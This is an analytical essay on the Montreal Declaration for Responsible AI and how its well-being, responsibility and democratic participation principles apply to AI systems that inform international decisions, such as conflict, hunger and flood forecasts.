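# The Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI: well-being, responsibility and democratic participation in international decisions

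## What the Montreal Declaration says and how it is meant to be read

The Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence is a voluntary statement of ethical principles, without legal force, for people who build, regulate or use artificial intelligence (AI). The Université de Montréal unveiled it on 4 December 2018 with the Fonds de recherche du Québec, a public research funder, after more than a year of research and consultation. The English edition of the Montréal Declaration (2018) is short, with two pages on how to read it, a one-page preamble, ten principles with numbered clauses under each, and a glossary.

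Most of the Montreal Declaration's clauses concern one person's dealings with a machine, as a patient, a pupil, a customer or a citizen. But the Declaration also addresses policymakers "at the local, national and international level", which raises the harder question of what its principles would require of an AI system that informs an international decision, meaning a choice that an international organisation makes, or that states make together or towards one another. Of the ten principles, those on well-being, responsibility and democratic participation bear most directly on this question. How far they reach depends on the Declaration's wording and on how it is meant to be read.

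### From seven values to ten principles

The project began at a forum on the socially responsible development of AI that the university organised in Montréal in early November 2017. In *The Montréal Declaration*, Yoshua Bengio (2018), a computer scientist and member of the drafting team, dates the first draft to that forum. A group of specialists in ethics, law, public policy and AI had proposed seven values as a starting point: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility.

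The team then took the draft to the public through what it called co-construction, in which citizens, experts and interested groups revise a text in workshops. According to the Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI*, more than 500 people took part in 15 workshops over three months. Each workshop opened with an introduction to AI and its ethical issues. Groups of five to eight people, with a facilitator, then discussed a scenario set in 2025 and drafted recommendations. One scenario concerned Soline, an elderly woman with dementia who could stay at home because a robot, Vigilo, prepared her pills and talked with her. Her family could check every interaction. Participants asked whether the robot's presence meant that relatives and medical staff were no longer responsible for her, and whether Soline would want her family to know everything.

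Marc-Antoine Dilhac, the philosopher who led the drafting, gave larger figures in testimony to Canada's parliament, available on openparliament.ca. He counted more than 20 events over eight months, mainly in Quebec but also in Paris and Brussels. The two counts probably cover different periods, since the project held workshops in the winter of 2018 and further activities in the autumn. Dilhac also gave three reasons for not leaving the work to experts. First, AI affects everyone, so everyone should have a say. Second, the dilemmas involve many values, and in a diverse society experts can clarify them but cannot settle them alone. Third, the public will not trust AI without taking part in the discussion, though he added that participation alone does not guarantee trust.

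The Declaration's headings keep five of the seven values, drop justice and knowledge, and add solidarity, equity, diversity, prudence and sustainable development. Justice seems to have become part of the equity principle, which calls for "a just and equitable society". Knowledge now appears in several clauses, on digital literacy (2.4), open research (5.10) and access to knowledge and digital tools (6.6).

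The process has obvious limits for international decisions. The scenarios covered education, health, smart cities, justice and work, but not diplomacy, foreign aid or security. Of the 18 people credited with writing the Montréal Declaration, all but Peter Railton, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, worked at institutions in Quebec. The Declaration acknowledges that its principles "reflect the moral and political culture of the society in which they were developed", and offers them to other societies as a basis for dialogue.

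### Ten principles and 62 clauses

Each principle has a one-sentence statement and four to ten clauses. Clauses are usually cited by two numbers, so clause 9.5 is the fifth under principle 9.

| No. | Principle | What it asks | Clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Well-being | AI systems must permit the well-being of all sentient beings to grow. | 5 |
| 2 | Respect for autonomy | Those who develop and use AI systems must respect people's autonomy and aim to increase their control over their lives and surroundings. | 6 |
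| 3 | Protection of privacy and intimacy | AI systems, and systems that collect and store data, must not intrude on privacy and intimacy. | 8 |
| 4 | Solidarity | AI development must be compatible with bonds of solidarity among people and generations. | 6 |
| 5 | Democratic participation | AI systems must be intelligible, justifiable and accessible, and subject to democratic scrutiny, debate and control. | 10 |
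| 6 | Equity | AI systems must contribute to a just and equitable society. | 7 |
| 7 | Diversity inclusion | AI systems must be compatible with social and cultural diversity and must not narrow people's choice of lifestyle or experience. | 6 |
| 8 | Prudence | Everyone involved in AI development must anticipate harmful consequences as far as possible and act to avoid them. | 5 |
| 9 | Responsibility | AI systems must not lessen the responsibility of human beings when a decision has to be made. | 5 |
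| 10 | Sustainable development | The development and use of AI systems must ensure strong environmental sustainability. | 4 |

The Declaration has 62 clauses. Dilhac told parliament there were 60 "subprinciples", presumably rounding. Principle 8 has two names in the English PDF, "Caution" in the table of contents and "Prudence" on its own page.

The team also issued policy recommendations, which are separate from the principles. Dilhac counted 35. The university's launch release, *Developing AI in a responsible way* (2018), lists eight, including an independent organisation for citizen scrutiny of AI, a policy for auditing and certifying AI systems, and a "non-predatory" model of international development that would not abuse low- and middle-income countries. That last recommendation addresses relations between states more directly than any of the Declaration's clauses.

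Nearly every clause depends on the term "AI system", which the Declaration abbreviates to AIS. The Montréal Declaration's glossary defines it as "any computing system using artificial intelligence algorithms", and adds that it may be software, a connected object or a robot. It defines AI as a set of techniques that let a machine simulate human learning, which means to learn, predict, make decisions and perceive its surroundings. The definition of an AI system can cover a crop forecast, a chatbot or a weapon, but it depends on the technique a system uses, not on what the system does to people. A model that has learned from past famines to predict the next one is clearly an AI system. A fixed formula, written by an official, that releases money when rainfall drops below a set level arguably is not, although it may affect just as many people. Two clauses avoid this problem, perhaps by accident,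 because they concern "the code for algorithms" (5.3) and "decision-making algorithms" (5.5), and the glossary's definition of an algorithm covers any finite and unambiguous series of operations.

### The reading rules and what they settle

The drafters called their principles "general and abstract" and gave five instructions for reading them.

- The list has no hierarchy. The last principle matters as much as the first, though circumstances may give one principle more weight than another or make it more relevant.
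- Readers must interpret the principles consistently, so that no conflict prevents anyone from applying them. As a general rule, one principle's application ends where another's field begins.
- The principles come from the culture of one society and can still serve as a basis for dialogue between cultures and countries.
- More than one interpretation is legitimate, but any interpretation has to be coherent.
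- The principles are ethical. People can nonetheless translate them into political language and interpret them in a legal way.

The second instruction matters most when two principles conflict. Dilhac gave parliament an example. Privacy is generally a matter of human dignity, he said, but it may count for less in medicine if two conditions drawn from other principles are met. The use of the data must help to improve patients' health (the well-being principle), and each person must consent to the collection and use of their data (the autonomy principle). He added that the rules for privacy would differ between medicine and banking.

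Consent makes this an easy case, though. Clause 3.6 gives every person extensive control over their personal data, and a patient who agrees to share records has exercised that control more than lost it. The case is harder without consent, as when a health authority wants to trace an epidemic through the records of people it has no time to ask. Well-being and privacy then conflict, and the reading rules do not determine which should take priority.

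A year after helping to write the Declaration, Bengio raised a conflict of this sort in *On the Morality of Artificial Intelligence* (Luccioni and Bengio, 2019). He and Luccioni asked how to reconcile fairness with sustainability when the two conflict in training a model. Longer training on more data may help a system serve all demographic groups equally well, but it may also emit more greenhouse gas. Clause 6.1 of the Declaration requires training that does not create or reproduce discrimination, and clause 10.1 requires hardware to aim for the greatest energy efficiency. Both clauses apply to the same training run. If each principle ends where the other begins, finding the boundary requires first deciding which matters more in this case, which was the original question. Luccioni and Bengio left it open.

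The rules exclude some answers. A developer cannot excuse a wasteful system because sustainability comes last in the list. The developer also cannot ignore emissions altogether because fairness matters more, since that reading would leave principle 10 with nothing to apply to. Someone who gives energy use great weight in one case and none in the next similar case fails the test of coherence. Many weightings remain permissible within those limits, and the Declaration gives no person or body the authority to choose among them.

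A legislature or a court could make the choice within one country, and the fifth instruction seems written with that in mind. States that decide together often have no such arbiter. The preamble makes the choice harder for them because it tells readers to take account of the social, cultural, political and legal context in which they apply the principles. Two states in different contexts could therefore reach different weightings while both following the instructions faithfully.

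The Declaration works better where it writes the compromise into a clause. Clause 5.5 opens the code of public decision-making algorithms to everyone, except where misuse would carry a high risk of serious danger. Clause 8.2 allows limits on access when misuse would endanger public health or safety and is also highly probable. The thresholds differ, but the clauses are compatible, and a reader can work out roughly what they require. Clause 5.10, however, calls for AI research to be open and accessible to all and includes no exception, so a reader has to borrow one from principle 8, as the general rule about mutual limits allows.

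### The preamble's warning against ruling by calculation

The preamble of the Montréal Declaration lists what AI may bring, from better health to a more unequal society. It then names a "first danger", "the illusion that we can master the future through calculations". The Declaration calls the wish to reduce society to numbers and rule it through algorithmic procedures "an old pipe dream", and gives two different kinds of reason for this view.

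Predictions from a system that has learned from past records may mislead people once conditions change, because in human affairs "tomorrow rarely resembles today". The glossary describes a related problem, "path dependency", in which old choices that no longer make sense keep shaping new ones. Training data can strengthen such choices. For example, a city that asks an AI system to optimise its road traffic may never consider whether it should move people in some other way.

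The other reason is that numbers "cannot determine what has moral value, nor what is socially desirable". Better forecasting weakens the first reason but not this one. A relief agency might know almost for certain which of two regions will go hungry first and still have to judge which has the stronger claim on its money. The warning is against letting a calculation decide which ends to pursue, a question the preamble leaves to citizens. It does not reject forecasting itself, since the same preamble counts calculating and predicting among the abilities that make AI useful.

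The preamble then makes public and private stakeholders, and policymakers up to the international level, responsible for ensuring that AI is compatible with "fundamental human capacities and goals". The intended audience therefore includes officials of international organisations. The page on addressees fits them less well, because it speaks of political representatives "whose citizens expect them" to act, and an international organisation has member states rather than citizens. None of the 62 clauses mentions a treaty, a foreign state or an international body. Clause 8.5 comes closest, by demanding that public institutions and businesses in dangerous sectors share "on a global scale" the errors they discover. Applying the Declaration to international decisions extends it in a way that its drafters invited but did not work out.

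### Status, signatories and use

Dilhac told parliament that the Declaration was not binding and compared it with the Declaration of Helsinki, the medical profession's statement of ethics for research on human subjects. Diane Poitras called it "a kind of voluntary code" in testimony to a parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca). The text provides for no audit of signatories, no complaints procedure and no penalty. A company that signs the Declaration and breaks a clause risks its reputation at most, whereas an engineer or a lawyer who breaks a professional code can lose a licence. The comparison with Helsinki is a little generous, because ethics committees and medical journals commonly require researchers to follow the Helsinki text, and no similar bodies enforce the Montreal Declaration.

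Anyone may sign the declaration. A November 2021 presentation by inven-t, a Université de Montréal group, reported that 2,369 citizens and 198 organisations had signed. The number of organisations has since grown. An undated copy of the project's list, *The organizations and companies that signed the declaration*, has 277 entries, and a newer copy has 306. They include the University of Waterloo, the Quebec Liberal Party, the construction firm Pomerleau, the professional order of Quebec's medical technologists and a school of information science in Morocco. The list slightly overcounts organisations, since at least one firm seems to appear twice, as "Prologue.AI" and as "Prologue AI".

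Since the launch, the project has mostly spread and adapted the text. News items on its site report a Japanese translation, a model code of ethics for health professionals who use AI, and a summer school on AI and human rights with about 40 participants from 20 countries. The latest item is *Improving access to AI for persons with disabilities* (2023). The grants are small; the project on disability received $13,276. Members of the team also helped run a public consultation for UNESCO.

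Other institutions have turned the principles into guides. The Montréal university hospital issued one for developers and users of AI in health care in March 2022, according to the project's page *Initiatives linked to the Declaration*. Obvia, the Quebec observatory on the social effects of AI, published the *Ethical reflection guide on AIS* (2025), which turns each principle into questions for a project team to ask about its own system. This is probably the most practical use of the Declaration so far, though a team can continue with its project even if its answers are unsatisfactory.

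The drafters described the declaration as "an open guidance document" that others should revise as knowledge, techniques and experience developed. According to Luccioni and Bengio, it was developed in 2017 and revised in 2018 after public feedback. No revised edition seems to have appeared since its publication in December 2018. The project's site offers the 2018 text in ten languages, and Obvia's 2025 guide still links to it.

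The web version differs from the PDF in ways that look like copying errors. It omits clause 2.3, which forbids public institutions from using AI systems to promote or discredit a particular conception of the good life, and prints clause 2.2 twice. In the preamble, it repeats one paragraph in place of the next, which likens the principles to points on a moral compass. The PDF is therefore the better version to quote when holding a public body to clause 2.3.

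Alexandre Bretel, a doctoral student in AI ethics, has looked into whether the text needs updating. In the autumn of 2023 he contacted nearly 150 signatory organisations and interviewed about ten. In *Rapport sur la mise en pratique de la notion de responsabilité* (2023), he concluded that the Declaration's concepts could accommodate new developments, including generative AI, although its recommendations might have to change. The evidence is thin, since the interviewees were a few willing signatories and Dilhac was one of the study's supervisors. Still, the conclusion is plausible, because such general principles go out of date slowly. The glossary has dated faster, with an entry for the adversarial networks that generated images in 2018 but none for language models.

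### Criticism of declarations of principle

This kind of generality is also the most common complaint against ethical declarations. Clause 1.1 says AI systems should help people improve their living conditions, health and working conditions, which could equally be said of roads or tax policy. Bretel's interviews suggest that many signatories read the Declaration as a general charter of ethics and signed it despite having little to do with computing. They often took "responsibility" to be a synonym for ethics. Other AI guidelines have a similar problem. Luccioni and Bengio cite a survey by Jobin and colleagues, which found that AI guidelines share many concepts but differ widely in what those concepts are taken to mean.

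The charge fits some clauses better than others. Clause 5.9 requires that people can easily tell whether they are dealing with a chatbot or a person. Clause 5.4 requires errors and data leaks to be reported to the authorities and to those affected, and clause 9.3 says that only humans may decide to kill. An outsider could check whether an organisation meets any of these requirements.

A second complaint is ethics washing, in which an organisation adopts principles to improve its reputation or avoid binding rules, but otherwise changes little. One of Bretel's interviewees, a signatory, came close to describing this. The interviewee thought that ethicists now regulate new technologies for longer and longer because this is cheaper for organisations and leaves them more flexible. Dilhac was aware of the danger, and told parliament that industry must stop wanting to write ethical principles in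 place of citizens and experts, or laws in place of parliaments.

Roberge, Senneville and Morin (2020), in *How to translate artificial intelligence?*, make the deeper objection that the Declaration defines in advance the problems it offers to solve and the part each actor may play in solving them. They argue that it acknowledges dangers only vaguely, which absorbs and disarms criticism. The design of the workshops lends this some support, since in the last stage the organisers asked participants for recommendations "to allow a responsible rollout and use of AI in Quebec", which takes the rollout for granted. But the finished text does rule out some uses of AI. Clause 2.2 forbids using it to impose a way of life through oppressive surveillance, and clause 9.3 would stop a fully autonomous weapon from choosing to kill.

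The drafters' answer to all of this is that principles come before law. Dilhac told parliament that fundamental principles should come first, then standards, regulation and legislation. Bengio wrote in the week of the launch that the principles should form the basis of new rules and laws, because existing ones did not always suit the new situations. Luccioni and Bengio added that legislation tends to react to events, so people who build AI should not wait for it. One of Bretel's interviewees similarly said that ethics compels less than law but can take effect sooner.

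This is a fair defence of a document from 2018, and it makes the Declaration's value depend on what comes after it. Poitras thought a voluntary code had been a normal first step, but she told the committee that the time had come "to impose binding rules or even ban certain unacceptable systems". A national parliament can do this by itself, whereas rules between states generally require a treaty or a decision that member governments accept. International principles may therefore remain without binding rules for much longer than national ones.

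## How AI systems inform international decisions

In the best-documented cases, an AI system informs an international decision by producing a forecast, summary or recommendation, and a person or official body formally decides. This is usually called decision support. Few AI systems make international decisions themselves. Several organisations, often in different countries, each control one part of the process, so it is hard to tell which of them a clause of the Declaration addresses.

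### From data to decision

The process usually has six steps. Someone collects data, such as records of deaths or river levels. A modelling team decides what to predict and trains a system to predict it. The system produces an output, typically a number or a map. An analyst may put that output into a brief with other information. A deciding body, such as a ministry or a UN agency, then makes the decision. Finally, the decision affects people, whether or not they use the system.

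Control over these steps differs a good deal between the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which forecasts deaths in armed conflict, and a flood plan for Nigeria backed by the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF).

| Step | Conflict forecasts from VIEWS | Flood money for Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Uppsala University's conflict records, plus public data on economies, climate and politics | River monitoring and weather data |
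| Model | Researchers in Oslo and Uppsala | Copernicus, the European Union's earth observation programme, and Google |
| Output | Expected deaths per month, open to everyone | Expected river flow at two places |
| Brief | Each government's own analysts, out of public view | None at the time, because officials had agreed thresholds in advance |
| Deciding body | The government or agency that receives the brief | The UN's Emergency Relief Coordinator, who endorsed the plan in advance |
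| Affected people | Residents of the country concerned | People living along the Benue River |

The analyst matters a great deal in the first case but hardly at all in the second, where officials had made their decision about two months before the flood warning.

The modelling team decides which deaths a forecast counts, and this choice is easy to overlook. VIEWS forecasts only deaths in state-based conflict, meaning fighting in which at least one side is a government. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (Iacus, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used data that also cover fighting between other armed groups and attacks on civilians. In those data, Mexico had 10,029 deaths in the year to July 2025, the sixth-highest total in the world. Yet Mexico is not among the ten deadliest countries in the VIEWS forecast for 2026, probably because most of its killings do not involve the state as a warring party. The VIEWS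 definition is reasonable for research on war, but an official who looked only at that list would miss the violence in Mexico.

### Forecasts of armed conflict

The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run VIEWS, which issues new forecasts every month. It uses data on past violence, social and economic indicators, climate, geography and political institutions (PRIO, 2025) to estimate deaths in each country for up to 36 months ahead. For Africa and the Middle East, VIEWS also estimates deaths within squares of about 55 by 55 kilometres and the probability that deaths will pass a given threshold, according to PRIO's project page.

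PRIO reports that VIEWS correctly predicted seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023. This test is fairly easy because large wars tend to continue, so repeating the previous year's list might have done about as well.

Conflict forecasts do worse on harder tests, as the VIEWS team has acknowledged. In *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) report that 87% of monthly death counts for countries are zero, as are 99% of those for small map squares, so a model can be right most of the time by always predicting zero deaths. In an earlier competition to forecast changes in the number of deaths, most entries scored worse on common measures than a forecast of no change. Even sophisticated models tended to miss the outbreak of fighting in previously peaceful places, where a warning would be most useful.

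A single expected number can also mislead. An expected toll of 1.2 deaths may mean that one or two people will almost certainly die, or that there is a 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 99% chance of none. A ministry would want to treat these two cases quite differently. For this reason, Hegre and colleagues asked 13 research teams to submit ranges of possible outcomes with their probabilities. The country totals that PRIO publicised for 2026, such as 28,300 deaths in Ukraine and 4,300 in Sudan, are still single central estimates.

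VIEWS is least accurate at the local scale. *The geometry of conflict* (Schincariol, 2026) found that VIEWS predicted that 19 squares on the border between Kenya and Somalia would each have more than seven deaths in the first half of 2023, but only seven did. Iacus and colleagues tested VIEWS on the year from August 2024. Across forecasts from one to twelve months ahead, its average score for small squares was 0.169 on a measure of fit where 1 is perfect, while their own model scored 0.576. Both studies present a rival model, and the second counted kinds of violence that VIEWS does not try to forecast, so it may understate how well VIEWS does its own task. Still, both studies and the VIEWS team's own findings suggest that the system is useful for judging which wars will remain severe, but much less useful for predicting which district will be attacked.

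Who acts on these forecasts is only partly known. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), a report to one of the project's funders, names the British, German and Canadian governments as users, including for internal planning. It adds that "due to political sensitivities" the researchers rarely learn how anyone uses the forecasts. The OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation lists the British foreign office and the UN's commission for Western Asia as partners, and notes that users can feed the data into their own risk dashboards. In 2025, more than 2,300 people downloaded VIEWS data from the UN's humanitarian data exchange. This is good evidence that the forecasts are used, but it does not show that a forecast has changed any particular decision.

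When PRIO reported in February 2026, several extensions of VIEWS were still pilots or proposals. PRIO had not yet released its planned forecasts of how many people will need aid. It was discussing automatic conflict alerts with the UN's humanitarian office (OCHA) and preparing a funding proposal with the World Food Programme (WFP) for hunger forecasts.

### Forecasts of hunger

In April 2026, the World Food Programme (WFP) released a new version of HungerMap Live, a website that monitors food security in more than 50 countries (de Bray, 2026, *New food alert platform helps humanitarians combat hunger*, UN News). More than 300 WFP analysts and dozens of partners supply its data, which cover official hunger classifications, government statistics, climate, markets and farming. The site shows current conditions and, for 16 countries that WFP regards as hunger hotspots, AI-assisted forecasts of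 food needs. Google supported the modelling. WFP intends the site for decision-makers, aid agencies, donors and communities. It announced no accuracy figure for the new forecasts.

Older WFP models have a clearer record, although they estimate current hunger in places without a recent survey rather than forecast future hunger. They combined an area's last survey result with data on conflict, prices, rainfall and vegetation. In tests they accounted for 81% of the variation in the share of people who ate too little, compared with 51% for the last survey result alone. In August and September 2021, researchers compared the models' estimates with daily telephone surveys. About 44% of the estimates fell within five percentage points of the survey figure. Nearly 8% were below 40% when the survey figure was above it, so those places looked better off than they were. Errors were most likely where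 conditions differed most from those in the training data, a weakness that the Declaration's preamble anticipates in predictions based on past records.

When these older models showed hunger rising, WFP intended to start a rapid survey and call in local analysts, so that people would check the estimate before anyone moved food. That safeguard depends on being able to run surveys, and WFP says its data coverage shrank by 25% in the year before the relaunch. Having fewer surveys makes a model more valuable as a substitute, but it also leaves less recent data for training the model and fewer chances to notice its errors.

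### Forecasts that release relief money

In anticipatory action, aid agencies act on a forecast before a disaster strikes. CERF describes how such a plan comes about. The senior UN official in a country asks the Emergency Relief Coordinator, who heads OCHA, for permission to develop one. If the Coordinator agrees, that official works with OCHA, the government and aid organisations to settle the trigger, the activities, the funding and a way of learning from the results. The Coordinator then endorses the plan, initially for two years. Once a forecast or measurement crosses the agreed threshold, an automated process allocates the money. OCHA's data centre assesses the available models and designs the triggers, and it also acts as a translator between forecasters and officials, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *What is anticipatory action?*

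By November 2025 CERF had committed $124.7 million to these plans in advance. It allocated $6 million to the Philippines within two minutes of a storm warning, and $4 million to Cuba within four minutes. But anticipatory action still receives less than 1% of humanitarian funding, according to OCHA's *Anticipatory Action*.

Many of the triggers involve little or no AI. The cholera trigger in the Democratic Republic of the Congo compares suspected cases, deaths and incidence over three weeks with fixed limits. The forecast-based trigger in Haiti requires more than 42 millimetres of rain in 48 hours and winds of at least 64 knots within 230 kilometres of the country.

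Nigeria's plan for flooding along the Benue River in Adamawa State is closer to the Declaration's subject because it uses AI. Either of two forecasts can trigger it. One is a forecast of at least 3,132 cubic metres of water per second at Wuroboki from Copernicus's Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS). The other is a forecast of 1,195 cubic metres per second at Kangli from Google's flood model, which uses machine learning. CERF says combining the two sources improves accuracy, gives longer warning and protects against the loss of either one.

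The river forecasts reached the threshold in early September 2025. According to Anticipation Hub (2025), a website on anticipatory action, Nigeria's own hydrological and meteorological agencies confirmed them. CERF released $5 million, and a UN-managed fund for Nigeria added $2 million. Within 72 hours, WFP had paid cash to more than 83,500 people, according to Anticipation Hub's *Nigeria’s National After-Activation Review* (2025). The review calls the activation successful but does not report how closely the flood matched the forecast. Its recommendations include stronger coordination, better thresholds, a central channel for community feedback, and including people missing from the social registers that agencies use to find recipients.

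According to WFP, the GloFAS forecast was the one that met the threshold. GloFAS relies mainly on a physical simulation of rain and rivers, so it arguably falls outside the Declaration's definition of an AI system, as a fixed rainfall formula does. Google's model clearly falls within the definition. If Google's forecast had crossed its threshold first, most of the Declaration's clauses would have applied to it, although the same residents would have received the same money.

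Smaller schemes use AI forecasts more directly. The charity GiveDirectly has used Google's flood predictions to send cash to people in Nigeria and Bangladesh before floods arrive, according to NetHope's *AI Supported Triggers for Cash Transfers, GiveDirectly*.

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) wants to apply the idea to food crises caused by conflict. It has contracted the VIEWS team to help design a financing mechanism in which conflict forecasts would feed automatically into decisions, as far as this is feasible. PRIO reported that the mechanism was still in development in February 2026. Conflict is much harder to forecast than a river. If an agency had paid out on the Kenya–Somalia border wherever VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in a square, at least 12 of the 19 payments would have gone to squares with seven or fewer deaths.

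### Language models that summarise and draft

A conflict forecast gives an analyst one more number to use in a brief, whereas a language model can write the brief itself by condensing reports, cables or speeches into a page for a minister or an ambassador.

The evidence for this in international organisations is much thinner than for forecasting. UN DESA's *UN Activities on AI Report 2024* counted 729 AI projects across the UN in 2024, up from 406 in 2023, but these include projects of every kind. UN CEB (2025), the board that brings together the heads of UN agencies, describes a task force set up after a meeting in October 2023 to give the agencies a more coherent approach. In February 2025 the information unit of the UN's political and peace operations departments gave a presentation on generative AI. The slides (UN DPPA-DPO, 2025) praise the technology for opening AI to people without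 technical expertise, and include a poll asking how often the audience used it at work. Staff very likely use such tools, but these sources don't show what they use them for or how often the results are wrong.

Errors in a summary would also be harder to measure than errors in a forecast of deaths or river flow, which can eventually be checked against a recorded outcome. Suppose a model summarizes 40 speeches from a debate and lists one delegation as supporting a proposal, when its ambassador had said only that the government would consider it. The mistake might be discovered at the vote, or never. To find it sooner, someone would have to compare the summary with the speeches, which is the work the model was meant to save.

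### How good AI forecasting is now

General-purpose AI has recently become very good at forecasting. The forecasting site Metaculus runs contests between AI bots and professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. This is a statistical tie, because if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

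The best individuals still did better than any single bot, and professionals took the top four places when Wilson ranked everyone separately. The choice of bots also mattered greatly, as a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by about 12 points per question. An agency therefore could not assume that whichever product it bought would match an expert.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on a benchmark that compares AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records, although the benchmark's human forecasts date from 2024.

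These results don't measure how well the systems described above perform. VIEWS is a specialised statistical system that estimates thousands of local death tolls every month, while the contest bots answer individual questions, mostly using language models. The contests do suggest that an analyst with a good bot could now get a reasonably good probability estimate for a well-defined event within minutes.

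The contests also leave out much of what makes an international decision difficult. The organisers choose questions whose answers will be clear within months. Typical questions in spring 2026 were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by a certain date. An official must first work out what to ask, and may care most about an outcome with no agreed measure, such as whether a ceasefire has lost the trust of both sides. Average scores also give little weight to a rare disaster that only one forecaster predicted.

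Forecasts made in contests rarely affect the events they predict. In practice, a warning of war may prompt mediation that prevents the war, making the forecast look wrong, or it may lead one side to arm. The contests also do not test what happens when an official relies on machine advice, which requires experiments on people.

### What sets international decisions apart

A domestic agency that uses AI badly usually answers, at least indirectly, to the people it affects. If Quebec's government used a faulty system to allocate home care, patients and their families could complain, go to court and vote against it. A German decision that draws on a VIEWS forecast may affect people in Sudan, but they have no vote in Germany. The residents of Adamawa did not choose the Emergency Relief Coordinator either. The German government answers mainly to its own voters, and the Coordinator mainly to UN member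 states.

International agencies often deal with affected people through those people's own government. This can help them, as in Nigeria, where national agencies confirmed the flood forecast and the Vice-President's office convened the later review, so people with local knowledge could question the plan. It may work badly in a war. A UN agency that consults only the government about a forecast does not hear from the population, and that government may be one of the parties attacking it, since state-based conflict by definition involves a government.

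VIEWS publishes its forecasts and code and relies on public data, so outsiders can examine the model more thoroughly than most commercial systems. But the public code doesn't show how a foreign ministry uses the forecasts. Its analysts may combine them with intelligence reports or a private message from another government, and the person affected cannot see those inputs or learn how much weight they carried. A flood plan with written thresholds is easier to follow, since anyone can look up the threshold that triggers funding.

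Finally, the supplier, the user and the affected people may all be in different countries. An American company and a European programme supply the forecasts for Nigeria's floods, and a UN fund pays. A project to improve weather warnings in East Africa has even more participants, according to the National Center for Disaster Preparedness' *AI for Early Warning Systems and Anticipatory Action*. Google's charitable arm funds it, and the partners are WFP, Oxford University, a European forecasting centre, a regional climate centre and the weather services of Kenya and Ethiopia. A farmer who lost a crop after a wrong forecast would find it hard to know which of them to approach, but the two national weather services at least give the affected countries a part in the work. VIEWS involves affected countries less, and PRIO gave it two points out of five for involving local and national actors.

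## The well-being principle and the comparison it requires

A forecast can change the lives of people who had no part in making it and will never see it. The Montréal Declaration's well-being principle protects them most directly because it covers an AI system's effects on people's lives, whoever runs the system. It states that developing and using AI systems "must permit the growth of the well-being of all sentient beings". The Declaration's glossary defines neither well-being nor sentient beings, so readers have to work out most of the meaning from the principle's five clauses.

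### What the five clauses require

| Clause | What it requires | Who would have to act | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | AI systems must help individuals improve their living conditions, health and working conditions. | Developers, and whoever acts on the output | Partly, by comparing conditions with and without the system |
| 1.2 | AI systems must let individuals pursue their preferences, as long as they do not harm other sentient beings. | Developers, and institutions that set the rules of use | Partly, since restrictions are visible but "harm" has no threshold |
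| 1.3 | AI systems must let people exercise their mental and physical capacities. | Developers and employers | Partly, by testing whether users keep their skills |
| 1.4 | AI systems must not cause ill-being unless they allow greater well-being than one could otherwise attain. | Whoever decides to adopt or keep the system | Only with an estimate of what the alternatives would have achieved |
| 1.5 | Using AI systems should not add to stress, anxiety or a sense of digital harassment. | Designers and operators | Yes for users, through surveys |

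The third column is an inference. The grammatical subject of each clause is the AI system or its use, and software cannot owe anyone a duty. When several organisations share a system, each can say that another is responsible. In the Nigerian flood plan, Google can test its river forecasts, but only the UN and its partners can find out whether the cash improved anyone's health.

Clause 1.1 is stricter than the principle it belongs to because it requires AI systems to help people. A system that changes nobody's life arguably "permits" well-being to grow, but it fails the clause. So does a conflict forecast that officials never open, however accurate it is. The VIEWS researchers rarely learn how governments use their forecasts, so they would struggle to show that their system meets the clause even if it does.

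Clause 1.2 protects the preferences of individuals, so a government could not use it to defend its own preferences. Clause 1.3 mostly affects the people who work with a system. An analyst who has spent five years editing a language model's drafts may no longer be able to write a brief alone. An employer could test this by occasionally asking the analyst to write one without the model.

Taken literally, clause 1.5 would count against a flood warning, because the warning is likely to make people anxious. The clause uses "should" where the other four use "must", but it has no exception for anxiety that does some good. Its last words, "by one's digital environment", suggest a narrower target, such as constant notifications or monitoring at work. That reading seems better, because a warning system could then alert people without breaching the clause. Fear of a real flood would instead fall under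 clause 1.4, where a large enough benefit can justify it.

### Clause 1.4 as a comparison

Clause 1.4 says that AI systems must not become "a source of ill-being" unless they allow us to achieve "a superior well-being than what one could attain otherwise". This is a test in two steps. If the system causes no ill-being, the clause has nothing more to say. If it does, someone must compare well-being with the system, W(S), with well-being under each available alternative, W(A). The system passes only if:

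W(S) > W(A) for every available alternative A

The word "could" makes this test demanding because it requires a comparison with the best alternative, not just with current practice. Suppose a relief agency scores its options on a scale of well-being. Doing nothing scores 100, using an AI forecast that harms a few people scores 125, and following a fixed rainfall rule scores 130. The AI forecast is better than doing nothing, but it fails clause 1.4 because the rainfall rule would do more good. A study that compared only the years before and after the agency bought the system would not reveal this failure.

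The clause does not specify how widely to search for alternatives. If every conceivable use of the agency's money counts, almost no system will pass, since a better use probably exists somewhere. A workable reading would limit the search to options the agency has the legal power, money and time to carry out.

The word "allows" is also ambiguous. A forecast's effects depend on what officials do with it. If a system only had to make greater well-being possible, the clause would forbid very little. It makes more sense to estimate the results that officials are likely to achieve, including the harm from missed crises and false alarms. Even then, the clause gives no guidance on whether a small chance of a disaster is as bad as many small incidents with the same expected death toll, although a cautious government might treat the first as worse.

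Three further choices can change the result:

- **Whose well-being counts.** The clause speaks of what "us" and "one" could attain, which might mean users, citizens or everyone. A foreign ministry that withdraws its aid workers after a conflict forecast may protect them while leaving local residents without a clinic. The principle's reference to all sentient beings favours the widest group, so the ministry should count the residents too.
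- **Over what period.** A published warning of war might bring a country more aid this year and discourage investors for the next ten. The same forecast could then pass over one year and fail over a decade. The Declaration's solidarity principle mentions bonds between generations, which is a reason to look further ahead, but no clause sets a period.
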